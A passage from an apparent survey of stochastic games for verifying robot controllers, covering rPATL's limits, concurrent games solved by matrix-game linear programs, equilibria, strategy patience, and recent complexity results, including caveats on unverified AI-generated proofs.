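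With F∞ and Fc, memoryless deterministic strategies are enough for an optimal result. With F0, the controller may have to remember how much reward it has accumulated. For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it collects but keeps the total only if it returns to base. Each attempt to collect another parcel succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise causes a permanent breakdown. With n parcels on board, making one more attempt and then returning gives an expected reward of 0.9(n + 1), which exceeds n only when n is below 9. The robot should therefore collect nine parcels and return, for an expected reward of 9 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.49. Under a memoryless deterministic strategy, the robot either returns immediately or keeps collecting until it breaks down, and earns nothing in both cases.

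A bound on an expectation still allows individual plays to use far more than the bound. If the battery has a fixed capacity, the engineer can use another extension, by Chen and colleagues, to require that with probability above 0.9 the robot succeeds and uses no more than 100 units in the same play.

### What rPATL cannot express

Nested coalition operators do not share a strategy. Consider again the robot at a door, which can wait or go through, reaching its goal with probability 0.5 and a dead end otherwise. The formula

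⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [G ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [F goal]]

is true at the door. The robot can wait for ever, and at every moment it still has the option of going through. But a robot that waits for ever never reaches the goal, and one that goes through loses the option half the time. The formula is appropriate if the engineer wants the robot to keep its options open, but misleading if the engineer wants one controller that does both things.

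*Stochastic Game Logic* (Baier, Brázdil and colleagues, 2007) introduces a logic in which an outer operator can fix a strategy for the formulas inside it. If strategies may depend on the history, no algorithm can check every formula of this logic. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) presents HyperSt², which can also compare strategies. One HyperSt² formula means that a player has a strategy at least as good as all its others against every fixed behaviour of the opponent. The robot has no such strategy, because the long route is better when the worker blocks and the short one is better when the worker keeps clear. Checking HyperSt² is also undecidable in general, but it becomes decidable with a fixed limit on the strategies' memory.

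rPATL also assumes that every player sees the current state and the whole history. Without that assumption, "the robot can guarantee success" becomes ambiguous. If a worker is already standing in one of two parallel aisles and the robot cannot see which, there is a route that succeeds with probability 0.99, but the robot does not know which one it is. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* distinguishes objective ability, for which a strategy only has to work from the actual state, from subjective ability, for which it has to work from every state that looks the same to the player. The robot has the objective ability to succeed with probability 0.9 but not the subjective ability, since tossing a coin gives it only 0.795. For PATL with limited observation, *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts a bound on the strategies' memory,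 because the problem is undecidable without one.

Merging a coalition into one player also assumes that its members coordinate perfectly. This is harmless in a fully observed turn-based game, but matters if the members move simultaneously. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two robots must push an object through a sliding door. Both must push the same way, left or right, while an opponent decides which side is open. If they push in different directions, the object breaks. If the robots share a source of random choices hidden from the opponent, they eventually get the object through with probability 1. If each has to randomise separately, they cannot guarantee a probability above 1/3.

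Basic rPATL treats everyone outside the coalition as an adversary, even a worker who only wants to finish another job. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) extends the logic to players who move simultaneously and have their own goals.

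## Games in which both sides move at once

Concurrent games model the common situation in which both sides act at once, such as when two robots commit to their next steps or a radio picks a channel while a jammer picks one to disrupt. In every state, both players choose an action knowing everything that happened earlier but not the other's current choice. In a turn-based game, whoever moves second knows what the other side has just done.

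### The model and its update

A two-player concurrent game has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each player in each state, and a transition function P(s, a, b, t), which gives the probability of moving from state s to state t when the controller picks a and the environment picks b. In *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) give a player with nothing to decide a single idle action, so a turn-based game is a concurrent game in which only one player has a real choice in each state.

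To update the estimate for a state s, the program builds a table with one row for each controller action aᵢ and one column for each environment action bⱼ. For a reachability objective, the entry is the average of the successors' current estimates:

zᵢⱼ = Σₜ P(s, aᵢ, bⱼ, t) · V(t).

This table is a matrix game, a single simultaneous choice in which the controller wants a high entry and the environment a low one. Both may choose at random. By the minimax theorem, every matrix game has a value, an average that the row player can guarantee and that the column player can prevent the row player from exceeding. The new estimate V(s) is that value, and a linear program finds it. The unknowns are v and the probabilities x₁, …, xₗ with which the controller plays its l rows:

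```
maximise    v
subject to  x₁·z₁ⱼ + x₂·z₂ⱼ + … + xₗ·zₗⱼ ≥ v    for every column j
            x₁ + x₂ + … + xₗ = 1
            xᵢ ≥ 0                              for every row i
```

Each column gives one constraint, that the average against that environment action is at least v. Random environment choices need no extra constraints, because they only average the columns. The dual program minimises over the column probabilities and gives the environment's best mixture.

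If the environment has only one action, the table has one column and its value is the largest entry. If the controller has only one action, the value is the smallest entry. The update for turn-based games is therefore a special case. In general, value iteration has to solve a linear program for every state in every round, which takes far more computation than finding a maximum or a minimum.

### Two doors

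Suppose that a robot must leave a room by the left or the right door while the environment obstructs one of them. The robot's chance of getting out depends on both choices:

| | Environment blocks left | Environment blocks right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Robot goes right | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Let x be the probability that the robot goes left. The linear program maximises v subject to

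- 0.4x + 0.9(1 − x) ≥ v, if the environment blocks left;
- 1.0x + 0.2(1 − x) ≥ v, if the environment blocks right.

The left-hand sides simplify to 0.9 − 0.5x and 0.2 + 0.8x. The first falls as x grows and the second rises, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at x = 7/13. Both then equal 8.2/13, or about 0.63. The environment can keep the robot from exceeding this value by blocking the left door with probability 8/13.

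The two turn-based versions give very different results:

| Timing | Robot's guarantee | Robot's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| robot first, environment sees its choice | 0.4 | go left |
| both at once | about 0.63 | go left with probability 7/13 |
| environment first, robot sees its choice | 0.9 | use the other door |

If the door choices are in fact simultaneous, 0.4 is a valid but pessimistic guarantee, since extra information can only help the environment. The pessimism accumulates over successive rooms, so for three such rooms in a row, the guarantee is 0.064 if the environment sees each choice and about 0.25 if it does not.

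The figure of 0.9 is unsound because it depends on the strategy "use the other door", which a robot cannot carry out if it cannot see the obstruction. If the environment blocks the left door with probability 8/13, such a robot succeeds with probability at most 0.63, whatever it does.

For any payoff table, the value is at least the largest row minimum and at most the smallest column maximum. Raising the estimated values of successor states never lowers an update, so the same ordering holds for whole games. The values of the two turn-based versions are therefore lower and upper bounds on the concurrent value, and if they are equal, the value is the same whether one side moves first or both move at once.

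Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, used a model of a futures market to show that making moves simultaneous sometimes changes the result and sometimes doesn't. Each month an investor decides whether to invest, and the market decides whether to bar the investor. Making these decisions simultaneous gained the investor nothing, because the market has the same information and can work out when investing is best. The researchers then added a rival who reduces the investor's profit by cashing in during the same month. Over three months, the turn-based model guaranteed the investor a profit of 3.75, by investing immediately. The concurrent model guaranteed about 4.33, because a rival who cannot see the investor's decision cannot be sure of matching it. The researchers also modelled an intrusion detector that chooses which attacks to look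 for. If the attacker sees that choice first, it picks an attack that the detector will miss, so the turn-based result is of little use.

A turn-based model with a well-informed environment is safe only if it still allows every combination of actions. The same researchers studied a network in which service providers warn each other about users who do not pay. An earlier turn-based model made the user finish with one provider before approaching the next. In the concurrent model, the user could approach several at once and obtain more unpaid services before the warnings spread. The earlier model excluded this behaviour, so a provider relying on that model would have underestimated its losses.

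### Random choices that the environment cannot predict

In the two-door room, a robot that always goes left guarantees 0.4, and one that always goes right guarantees 0.2. The robot can guarantee more only by choosing at random, because the environment then has no single reply that works well against both doors. The controller's table must therefore store a probability distribution for each state instead of a single action.

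The guarantee of 0.63 assumes that the environment cannot predict which door the robot will draw, though it may know the probability 7/13. If it knows the seed of the robot's random number generator, it can block the chosen door every time, and the robot succeeds with probability 7/13 × 0.4 + 6/13 × 0.2 ≈ 0.31, which is less than the 0.4 guaranteed by always going left. If the environment learns the outcome with probability q, independently of which door is drawn, the mixture guarantees (8.2 − 4.2q)/13, which is above 0.4 only while q is below about 0.71.

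The robot also has to make a new draw on every trip. If it draws once in the morning and uses the same door all day, its choice is predictable after the first trip, and its average chance of success on later trips is again 0.31. If the environment is an attacker, the engineer therefore also has to protect the random number generator. A careless pedestrian who does not react to the robot cannot exploit a predictable generator, but a worst-case model may be wrong for such a pedestrian.

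### Hide or run

In some concurrent games, the controller can get as close as it likes to the value but never reach it. Suppose that a robot behind a wall has to get to a gate, and an opponent has one ball to throw. In each round, the robot hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws:

| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hides | another round | robot wins |
| Robot runs | robot wins | robot loses |

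If the opponent throws while the robot hides, the ball is gone and the robot can walk to the gate. If the robot runs with probability ε > 0 in every round, it eventually runs and wins against an opponent who never throws, while an opponent who throws hits it with probability ε. The robot therefore wins with probability at least 1 − ε, and since ε can be arbitrarily small, the value of the game is 1.

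However, no strategy guarantees that the robot reaches the gate with probability exactly 1. If the robot never runs, the opponent can wait forever and the robot never reaches the gate. If it runs with positive probability in some round, the opponent can throw in the first such round, and the robot loses with positive probability. The same argument applies to strategies that depend on the history.

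The same difficulty appears in the update, which replaces the estimate V with 1/(2 − V), the value of the table with rows (V, 1) and (1, 0). Starting from 0, the estimate after n updates is n/(n + 1), so the first three are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The estimates approach 1 slowly, and a program that stops when they hardly change can return one that is still some way below 1.

The number n/(n + 1) is also the value of the game when the robot has only n rounds. In that game it does have an optimal strategy, which is to run with probability 1/(k + 1) when k rounds are left. Nine rounds are enough to guarantee 0.9, and 99 rounds to guarantee 0.99. The robot has to count the rounds to follow this strategy.

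Whether a player can always attain the value exactly depends on whether it is trying to reach the target or avoid it. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) recount in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* that a player with a reachability objective always has a memoryless strategy within any chosen margin of the value, while the opponent has a memoryless strategy that is exactly optimal. A controller that aims to avoid bad states is in the opponent's position, so it can attain its value, though it may need to make random choices.

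### How small the probabilities can become

The patience of a memoryless strategy is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability it uses. In hide or run, a strategy that guarantees 0.99 needs a patience of 100. Larger games can require vastly greater patience.

Put n opponents in a row. Beating one brings the robot to the next, and beating the last one wins. If the robot hides while an opponent waits, it goes back to the first, and every opponent has a ball again. Let pₖ be the probability that the robot runs at opponent k. Now suppose that opponent k always throws and the others always wait. In one attempt from the start, the robot

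- loses with probability p₁ · … · pₖ;
- wins with probability p₁ · … · pₖ₋₁ · (1 − pₖ) · pₖ₊₁ · … · pₙ;
- otherwise starts again.

To win in the end with probability at least 0.9, the robot needs the chance of winning an attempt to be at least nine times the chance of losing it. This requires

pₖ ≤ (1/9) · pₖ₊₁ · … · pₙ.

The upper limits, from the last opponent back to the first, are 1/9, 1/9², 1/9⁴, 1/9⁸ and so on, with the exponent doubling for each extra opponent. With five opponents, p₁ can be at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and with eight, at most about 10⁻¹²². Each probability must also be above 0, because otherwise the robot would never get past an opponent who waits.

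Patience that grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ is doubly exponential. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) proves a doubly exponential lower bound with a family of games that have 2n + 3 states, only one of which involves chance. The bound applies to both optimal and near-optimal strategies. According to Asadi and Chatterjee, near-optimal memoryless strategies for either player can need doubly exponential patience, but never more.

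These tiny probabilities cause three problems for a controller. First, writing them in ordinary binary takes exponentially many digits, although the reachability player's near-optimal strategies can be written more compactly in a floating-point style of notation. Second, if software rounds p₁ to 0, the guarantee in the row of opponents drops from 0.9 to 0, since the first opponent can wait forever. Third, even with exact probabilities, success can take extremely long. If all five opponents always wait, the robot needs an average of at least 9³¹ ≈ 4 × 10²⁹ attempts, which would take more than ten trillion years at a billion attempts per second.

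These are worst cases, and many useful games are much less extreme. In the three-month investor game, the smallest positive probability in the published strategy is about 0.035, so its patience is less than 30. Still, an engineer should check the smallest probability in a strategy before installing it. If it is tiny, an objective with a deadline is more informative because it counts late success as failure.

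### rPATL on concurrent games

The coalition operator of rPATL keeps its meaning, and model checking proceeds as before, except that it solves a matrix game wherever it previously took a maximum or minimum. Each row of the matrix is a joint action of the coalition, so two robots with three actions each give nine rows. The linear program that solves the game may correlate the robots' random choices, so the robots need a shared source of randomness that their opponents cannot see.

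These games are also determined, but the lack of optimal strategies matters when a bound exactly equals the value. In hide or run, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [F gate] is false because no single strategy reaches the gate with probability 1. The checking rule of Kwiatkowska and colleagues would count the formula as true, because it compares the bound with the value, which is 1. Computing the value first and then setting the required probability slightly below it avoids the problem.

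### Environments with aims of their own

Another robot crossing the same floor usually wants to reach its own goal, not to stop the first one. To represent this, a bimatrix game has two payoffs in each cell, one for each player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. There may be several, and a social-welfare equilibrium is one with the largest sum of payoffs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate it with a stag hunt, in which one player faces a coalition of two others. The first number in each cell is the single player's payoff:

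| | Neither of the others cooperates | One cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player refuses | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Player cooperates | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

Everyone refusing is an equilibrium with payoffs 2 and 4. Everyone cooperating is another, with payoffs 6 and 9, and it is the social-welfare equilibrium. A third equilibrium, with random choices, also gives 2 and 4. The player can guarantee 2 by refusing. If it cooperates, expecting the equilibrium payoff of 6, and the others refuse, it gets 0.

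In the extended logic, the formula ⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩max≥x (P[ψ₁] + P[ψ₂]) means that the two coalitions have a social-welfare equilibrium where their success probabilities add up to at least x. A matching operator for costs uses the equilibrium with the smallest sum. The equilibrium must hold from every state, including those the players would reach only by deviating from it. The algorithm resembles the one for matrix games, but at each state it finds all equilibria of a bimatrix game and selects one with the best sum. For objectives without a deadline, it is not known whether exact equilibria always exist, so the method accepts strategies from which no player can gain more than a small ε by deviating. It also requires that the outcome of each player's objective is eventually settled with probability 1, whatever the players do, because the estimates may otherwise oscillate.

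Suppose two robots must swap corners on a 5 × 5 grid. If one robot is hostile, the other can guarantee a probability of about 0.91 of reaching its goal without a crash, but in an equilibrium both reach their goals with probability 1.

This second figure depends on more than the transition probabilities. The other robot must have the aims in the model and pursue them well, and both robots must settle on the same equilibrium. In another example from the same work, two radio users each have energy for one transmission, and their signals interfere if they transmit together. In one equilibrium the first user waits, and in another the second user waits. Both give certain success, but if each user follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, they transmit together and may both fail. In a standard test game with 12 actions per player, the researchers' program found more than 500,000 equilibria.

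The method also assumes that once one robot has reached its goal, it will help the other reach its own. The definition of a Nash equilibrium alone does not guarantee this, because the first robot would be no worse off if it blocked the second.

A bound on the sum of the two robots' success probabilities can still allow an unfair split. With a total of 1, one robot could always succeed while the other always fails, whereas a total of 1.8 ensures that each succeeds with probability at least 0.8.

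With more than two parties, an equilibrium protects against one party deviating alone but not against two deviating together. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extended the logic to any number of coalitions. One of its examples shows that even the best equilibrium may be poor. Three players can each put up to €10 into a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among them. If all invest everything, each gains €10. But each euro invested returns only 67 cents to the person who invested it, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to invest.

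An equilibrium is most useful when one organisation designs both sides, or can use rewards and penalties to give the other party the aims it is assumed to have. For a safety requirement, it is also sensible to compute the equilibrium strategy's worst-case value by fixing that strategy and letting the other side do anything.

### Choosing a timing model

The choice between a concurrent and a turn-based game depends on what each side knows when it moves, rather than on exact timing. If a worker steps into an aisle one second after the robot but cannot see it, their moves count as simultaneous. A jammer that can predict the radio's next channel, however, is moving second, even if both signals start together. An engineer can decide this separately for each state, because a concurrent game may contain states where only one side has a choice of moves. A concurrent game hides only the current move,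 so if earlier moves or the present state are also hidden, the engineer needs a model with imperfect sensing.

When it is unclear what the environment can see, the turn-based game in which it sees the controller's move is still the one to solve first, because that game also takes less computation and its strategy needs no random choices. In the two-door example, its guarantee meets a requirement of 0.35.

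If the requirement is 0.6, the first guarantee of 0.4 is too low. The engineer can then solve the game in the opposite order, just to see how much timing could matter. The result is 0.9, so there is room for improvement. The concurrent game gives 0.63, which meets the requirement if the robot can keep its random choices secret. If the requirement is 0.95, even a robot that sees the environment's move before choosing its own falls short, so the engineer has to change the robot or the building, or find a justified limit on what the environment can do.

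## How hard stochastic games are to solve in theory

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Here the input is a list of the game's states, actions and probabilities. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for MDPs, but nobody has found one for turn-based stochastic games or proved that none exists.

Stochastic games are hard to solve because they combine an opponent with chance. A game with no opponent is an MDP. If there is an opponent but no chance, a program can find the states from which the controller wins by working backwards from the target, looking at each move once. Games with only a few random states are also tractable, because Gimbert and Horn's algorithm for simple stochastic games takes time that grows with the factorial of the number of random states but only polynomially with the rest of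 the game. The factorial is 720 for six random states and more than 10¹⁸ for twenty.

### Why a strategy is a short proof

Suppose that the controller has two actions in each of 100 states. It then has 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ deterministic memoryless strategies, far too many to try, but checking any single one is quick. Fixing the controller's strategy leaves an MDP in which only the environment chooses, and a linear program finds the worst case:

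```
maximise    the sum of V(s) over all states
subject to  V(s) = 1    if s is in the target
            V(s) = 0    if the environment can keep the play out of the target
            V(s) ≤ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · V(t)    otherwise, for every remaining action a
```

A good strategy is therefore a certificate, a short proof that the controller can reach a required probability. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. Condon's question, whether the max player can win with probability above ½, is in both. For a "no", the certificate is a min player strategy that keeps the probability at or below ½. In the workshop, "take the long route" proves the robot can guarantee 0.8, and "always block" proves it cannot guarantee 0.9.

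This result has been standard since Condon's 1992 paper. It means the problem is unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, because NP and coNP would then be the same class, which most researchers doubt. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) gives a slightly stronger classification, UP ∩ coUP, in which each answer has exactly one valid certificate. The values can serve as the certificate because a game has only one list of them, even though it may have many optimal strategies. Neither classification provides a fast way to find the certificate.

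### Improving a strategy step by step

Strategy iteration starts with any memoryless strategy for the controller and repeats two steps. It solves the MDP that the strategy leaves to the environment, which gives the strategy's worst-case value in every state. It then looks for an action that would raise some of these values without lowering any, and switches to it. A robot that starts with "short" has a worst case of 0.6, finds that "long" gives 0.85, switches, and stops. The values never fall and at least one rises, so no strategy comes up twice and the procedure must end at an optimal one. (Without discounting, a necessary switch may leave all the values unchanged, so the program also has to compare a second, finer number for each state.)

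Each round takes polynomial time, but the number of rounds depends on which improving switch the program makes. Avis and Friedmann (2017) proved that one natural rule, which considers the possible switches in rotation, can take exponentially many rounds. For Dantzig's rule, which picks the switch with the largest immediate gain, *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) shows that no polynomial in the numbers of states and actions alone bounds the number of rounds, even in games without chance. Strategy iteration does have such a bound when rewards are discounted by a factor that stays constant as the games grow.

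Choosing the switches at random gives a better bound. Walter Ludwig introduced this approach to simple stochastic games in 1995, and Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games*, describes its general form:

1. Start with any memoryless strategy for one player.
2. Pick at random an action that the strategy does not use, remove it, and solve the smaller game by the same method.
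3. Put the action back. If switching to it improves nothing, the strategy is optimal.
4. Otherwise make the switch and run the method again on the whole game, starting from the improved strategy.

If one player controls n states with two actions each, the expected number of improvements is at most e^(2√n). For 100 states this is about 5 × 10⁸, compared with 10³⁰ strategies. The average is over the algorithm's random choices, so the bound holds for every game, even one built to be difficult. Zwick extended the bound to states with more actions. With m actions in total, it is e^(2√(m − n)), or about 2 × 10¹² for 100 states with three actions each. Such bounds are subexponential, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

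### Other objectives in turn-based games

A faster algorithm for simple stochastic games would also give faster algorithms for several other games. In a mean-payoff game, the controller earns a reward at every step and tries to maximize its long-run average. In a parity game, every state has a number, and the controller wins if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. This condition can express requirements such as "every request is eventually answered". *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) cites a 2009 theorem by Andersson and Miltersen that the turn-based stochastic versions of these games, as well as discounted games, are equivalent to simple stochastic games. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them yields polynomial-time algorithms for the others.

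The versions without chance may be easier. Parity games without chance reduce to mean-payoff games without chance, which reduce to simple stochastic games, but nobody knows a reduction in the opposite direction.

Knowing a game's values does not always provide a controller. For mean-payoff games without chance, Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, prove that finding optimal strategies from the values is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as solving the game from scratch. It is still as hard when one player's optimal strategy is also given. Computing the other player's best reply to that strategy is not enough, because a best reply need not be optimal. In the workshop, "keep clear" is a best reply to a robot that always takes the long route, but a worker committed to it lets the robot get 0.99 by taking the short route.

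### Values as the fixed point of a contraction

The faster algorithms of 2026 treat the values as a point in a space with one coordinate per state. Updating every state's estimate once moves the point, and a fixed point is one the update leaves unchanged. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate.

If two lists of estimates differ by at most D in every state, the averages over successors also differ by at most D, and so do the maxima and minima of those averages. The update therefore never increases the largest difference between two lists. If the game also stops with probability γ before each move, with a payoff of 0, the update multiplies that difference by at most 1 − γ. This makes the update a contraction, and by a theorem of Stefan Banach from 1922 it has exactly one fixed point. The stopping probability removes the ambiguity at the door,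 where every number from 0.5 to 1 satisfied V = max(V, 0.5). The equation becomes V = (1 − γ) · max(V, 0.5), and its only solution is 0.5 · (1 − γ).

γ may have to be extremely small to leave the answer almost unchanged. For example, a game that is won after 50 heads in a row, with the count restarting after every tail, has value 1, but winning takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ tosses on average. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping before each toss therefore reduces the value almost to 0, and a suitable γ is well below 10⁻¹⁵. Value iteration, which repeats the update, may need a number of rounds proportional to 1/γ, which is exponential in the length of the game's description.

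*Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* (Feodorov and Haslebacher, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids this dependence on γ. The algorithm keeps a region that contains the fixed point and evaluates the update at a central point c. The direction in which the update moves c rules out part of the region, which the algorithm then removes. An earlier algorithm by Chen, Li and Yannakakis also needed only polynomially many evaluations, but it found each central point by brute force. The new algorithm uses points that are slightly less central, which it finds much faster by computing volumes.

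That alone would still take exponential time in the number of coordinates d. The algorithm therefore divides the coordinates into about √d groups of about √d each, using the decomposition theorem of Chen, Li and Yannakakis. An outer search tries numbers for one group, and an inner search solves for the rest. Each search has only about √d coordinates, but the numbers of evaluations multiply across groups. For a simple stochastic game with n states and a description of length |G|, the total time is |G|^O(√n log n), where O(…) leaves out constant factors. This is close to the randomised bound, but the algorithm uses no random choices. Chen, Li and Yannakakis call it the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for these games.

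### The shrinking cube

Soleymani and Farina's algorithm of October 2026 maintains a cube that contains the fixed point, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state. If the cube has side D, each round either raises the lower bound or lowers the upper bound by D/8 in every coordinate. The new side is 7D/8, so 260 rounds are enough to shrink a cube of side 1 to side 2⁻⁵⁰.

In the workshop, the bounds start at 0 and 1. The first round must raise the lower bound for "delivered", whose value is 1, and reduce the upper bound for "failed", whose value is 0. Either change is safe for the aisle, whose value is 0.6, and the start, whose value is 0.85. In general, the algorithm has to recognise when a value lies within D/8 of one of its bounds. Otherwise, it may change either bound.

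It does so in two stages. The first stage divides the coordinates into two halves, according to how far apart their bounds are. (The second stage shifts the bounds, so the distances may differ.) The algorithm fixes one half at the middle of the box, solves the smaller problem for the other half, and then swaps the halves. It combines the answers into a point x. If the update hardly moves x, x is close to the fixed point and the search ends. Otherwise, the updated point shows which bounds are nearest to the true values and which are farthest. But this test is reliable only for bounds within a tiny distance of those extremes, roughly γ² times the required accuracy.

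The second stage extends the reliable range to D/8. Moving the bounds by one tiny distance at a time would again take exponentially many steps, so Soleymani and Farina adapt AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers by voting. Each vote comes from testing a shifted copy of the box, and the algorithm tracks how many wrong votes could remain. The number of tests then depends on the logarithm of the tiny distance.

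Halving the coordinates again and again gives about log d levels of recursion, each of which multiplies the cost by a factor with an exponent proportional to log d. For accuracy ε, the total number of operations is at most

(log 1/(γε))^(C · log² d),

where C is an unspecified constant. In a simple stochastic game, log 1/(γε) is polynomial in the length of the input, so the running time is quasipolynomial. It grows faster than every polynomial, but more slowly than the subexponential bounds. The table gives the exponent in each bound for a game whose description is polynomial in its number of states n:

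| Method | Exponent, without constants | Random choices | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| trying every strategy | n | no | elementary |
| Ludwig, two actions per state | √n | yes | established since 1995 |
| Feodorov and Haslebacher | √n · log² n | no | in the proceedings of FOCS 2026, a refereed conference |
| Soleymani and Farina | log³ n | no | preprint |

The last bound does not help in choosing software. With constants of 1 and logarithms to base 2, log³ n is smaller than n only above about 980 states, and the constants in the proof are far larger than 1. The proof's limit on the voting rounds needed for one set of decisions exceeds 10²⁵ even for a game with two states. The actual number may be far lower, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

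### How firmly the quasipolynomial bound stands

Soleymani and Farina give a full proof, but they count each arithmetic operation as one step, however many digits the numbers have. They say that accounting for the digits is straightforward but do not do it. The gap looks minor, because the numbers that specify a simple stochastic game's fixed-point problem have only polynomially many digits, but referees would still have to check it.

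OpenAI released further evidence in the same month. According to Soleymani and Farina, its preprints include quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games with and without chance, and for games that combine mean payoff with parity. Because the turn-based classes are equivalent, the algorithm for mean-payoff games with chance would also solve simple stochastic games. That algorithm relies on monotonicity, meaning that raising the estimates never lowers an update, whereas Soleymani and Farina's algorithm works for any ℓ∞ contraction, so an error in one argument would not necessarily affect the other.

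An unreleased OpenAI model produced these preprints as part of a collection of 722 manuscripts. Many of the proofs in the collection have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that nobody had independently verified the claims and that, according to OpenAI, some of the proofs without a Lean version could contain problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts without Lean proofs. Public accounts of the release do not establish whether the mean-payoff proofs have Lean versions.

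A Lean proof would confirm the quasipolynomial bound for simple stochastic games only if its formal statement matched the theorem in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a mismatch of this kind in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. The quasipolynomial bound is probably correct but still needs independent checking.

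More recent work has not replaced it. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026), by Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, proves that games without chance can be solved in polynomial time on average after small random changes to their numbers. The theorem does not cover games with chance. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for ARRIVAL* (2026), a preprint from November, concerns a token that moves through a network of switches without players or chance. The related contraction uses the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the differences between coordinates, and the algorithm depends on how the switches route tokens. Also in November, Asadi and Chatterjee still described a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based stochastic games as a major open problem.

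### Concurrent games

In concurrent games, computing the exact value is a different problem from approximating it, because the value may be irrational. In a variant of "hide or run", whenever the robot hides and the opponent waits, the robot loses half the time and otherwise plays another round. If V is the value of this game, the table for each round has rows (V/2, 1) and (1, 0), which gives V = 1/(2 − V/2). The value is therefore the irrational number 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

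Asadi and Chatterjee study the exact problem of deciding whether the value is at least a given threshold. They show that it is in both ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution, and the corresponding class for "no" answers. They also show that it is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a number is positive when it is given as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Repeated squaring can give such a number exponentially many digits, and no polynomial-time method for finding its sign is known. The results hold for reachability and for long-run average rewards.

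Asadi and Chatterjee prove that approximating the value to within a chosen ε is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have an answer a program can check in polynomial time. The related question of whether the value is at least α + ε or at most α − ε is in NP ∩ coNP, as it is for turn-based games. The usual proof does not work here because of the tiny probabilities in near-optimal strategies. Even with the floating-point notation for these probabilities, earlier methods of checking a strategy needed a hypothetical subroutine for NP problems, which the new proof removes. The proof is in a preprint, and some caution is reasonable because a 2004 proof of a similar claim for reachability was found to be wrong in 2008.

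The shrinking cube also gives a quasipolynomial approximation for Shapley's discounted games, but this does not extend to concurrent reachability games. Approximating their values by discounting may require a doubly exponentially small γ, which makes log(1/γ) exponential, so the bound is no longer quasipolynomial.

### The cost of checking rPATL

For turn-based games, Chen, Forejt and colleagues give two complexity results for their logic:

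| Formulas | Complexity of checking |
|---|---|
| without F0 rewards, and with step bounds written in unary | NP ∩ coNP |
| all of rPATL | NEXP ∩ coNEXP |

In unary notation, the number k is k strokes long. In decimal notation, the bound in "within 1,000,000 steps" has only seven digits, but the usual algorithm makes a million updates, so its running time is exponential in the length of the number.

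F0 rewards can require a similar amount of memory. In the parcel example, the robot had to count to nine. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻³⁰ instead of 0.9, the robot should collect 2³⁰ − 1 parcels, which is more than a billion. It has to count them all, even though the probability takes only about 30 binary digits to write. NEXP and coNEXP allow for this because their certificates may be exponentially long.

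Nested formulas require little extra computation, because the program solves at most one game per operator. If the quasipolynomial bound holds, it also applies to formulas of the first kind that contain only probability operators.

### From program text to state space

All these bounds take the list of states as the input, but engineers describe the game with a program, which can be much shorter than that list. In a workshop divided into a grid of 20 × 20 squares, one robot can be in 400 positions. Ten robots have 400¹⁰ ≈ 10²⁶ joint positions, although each extra robot may add only a line to the program. Storing one byte for each joint position would fill a hundred trillion one-terabyte drives. Adding a counter from 0 to 999, for example to track a budget or a deadline, can multiply the number of states by a thousand.

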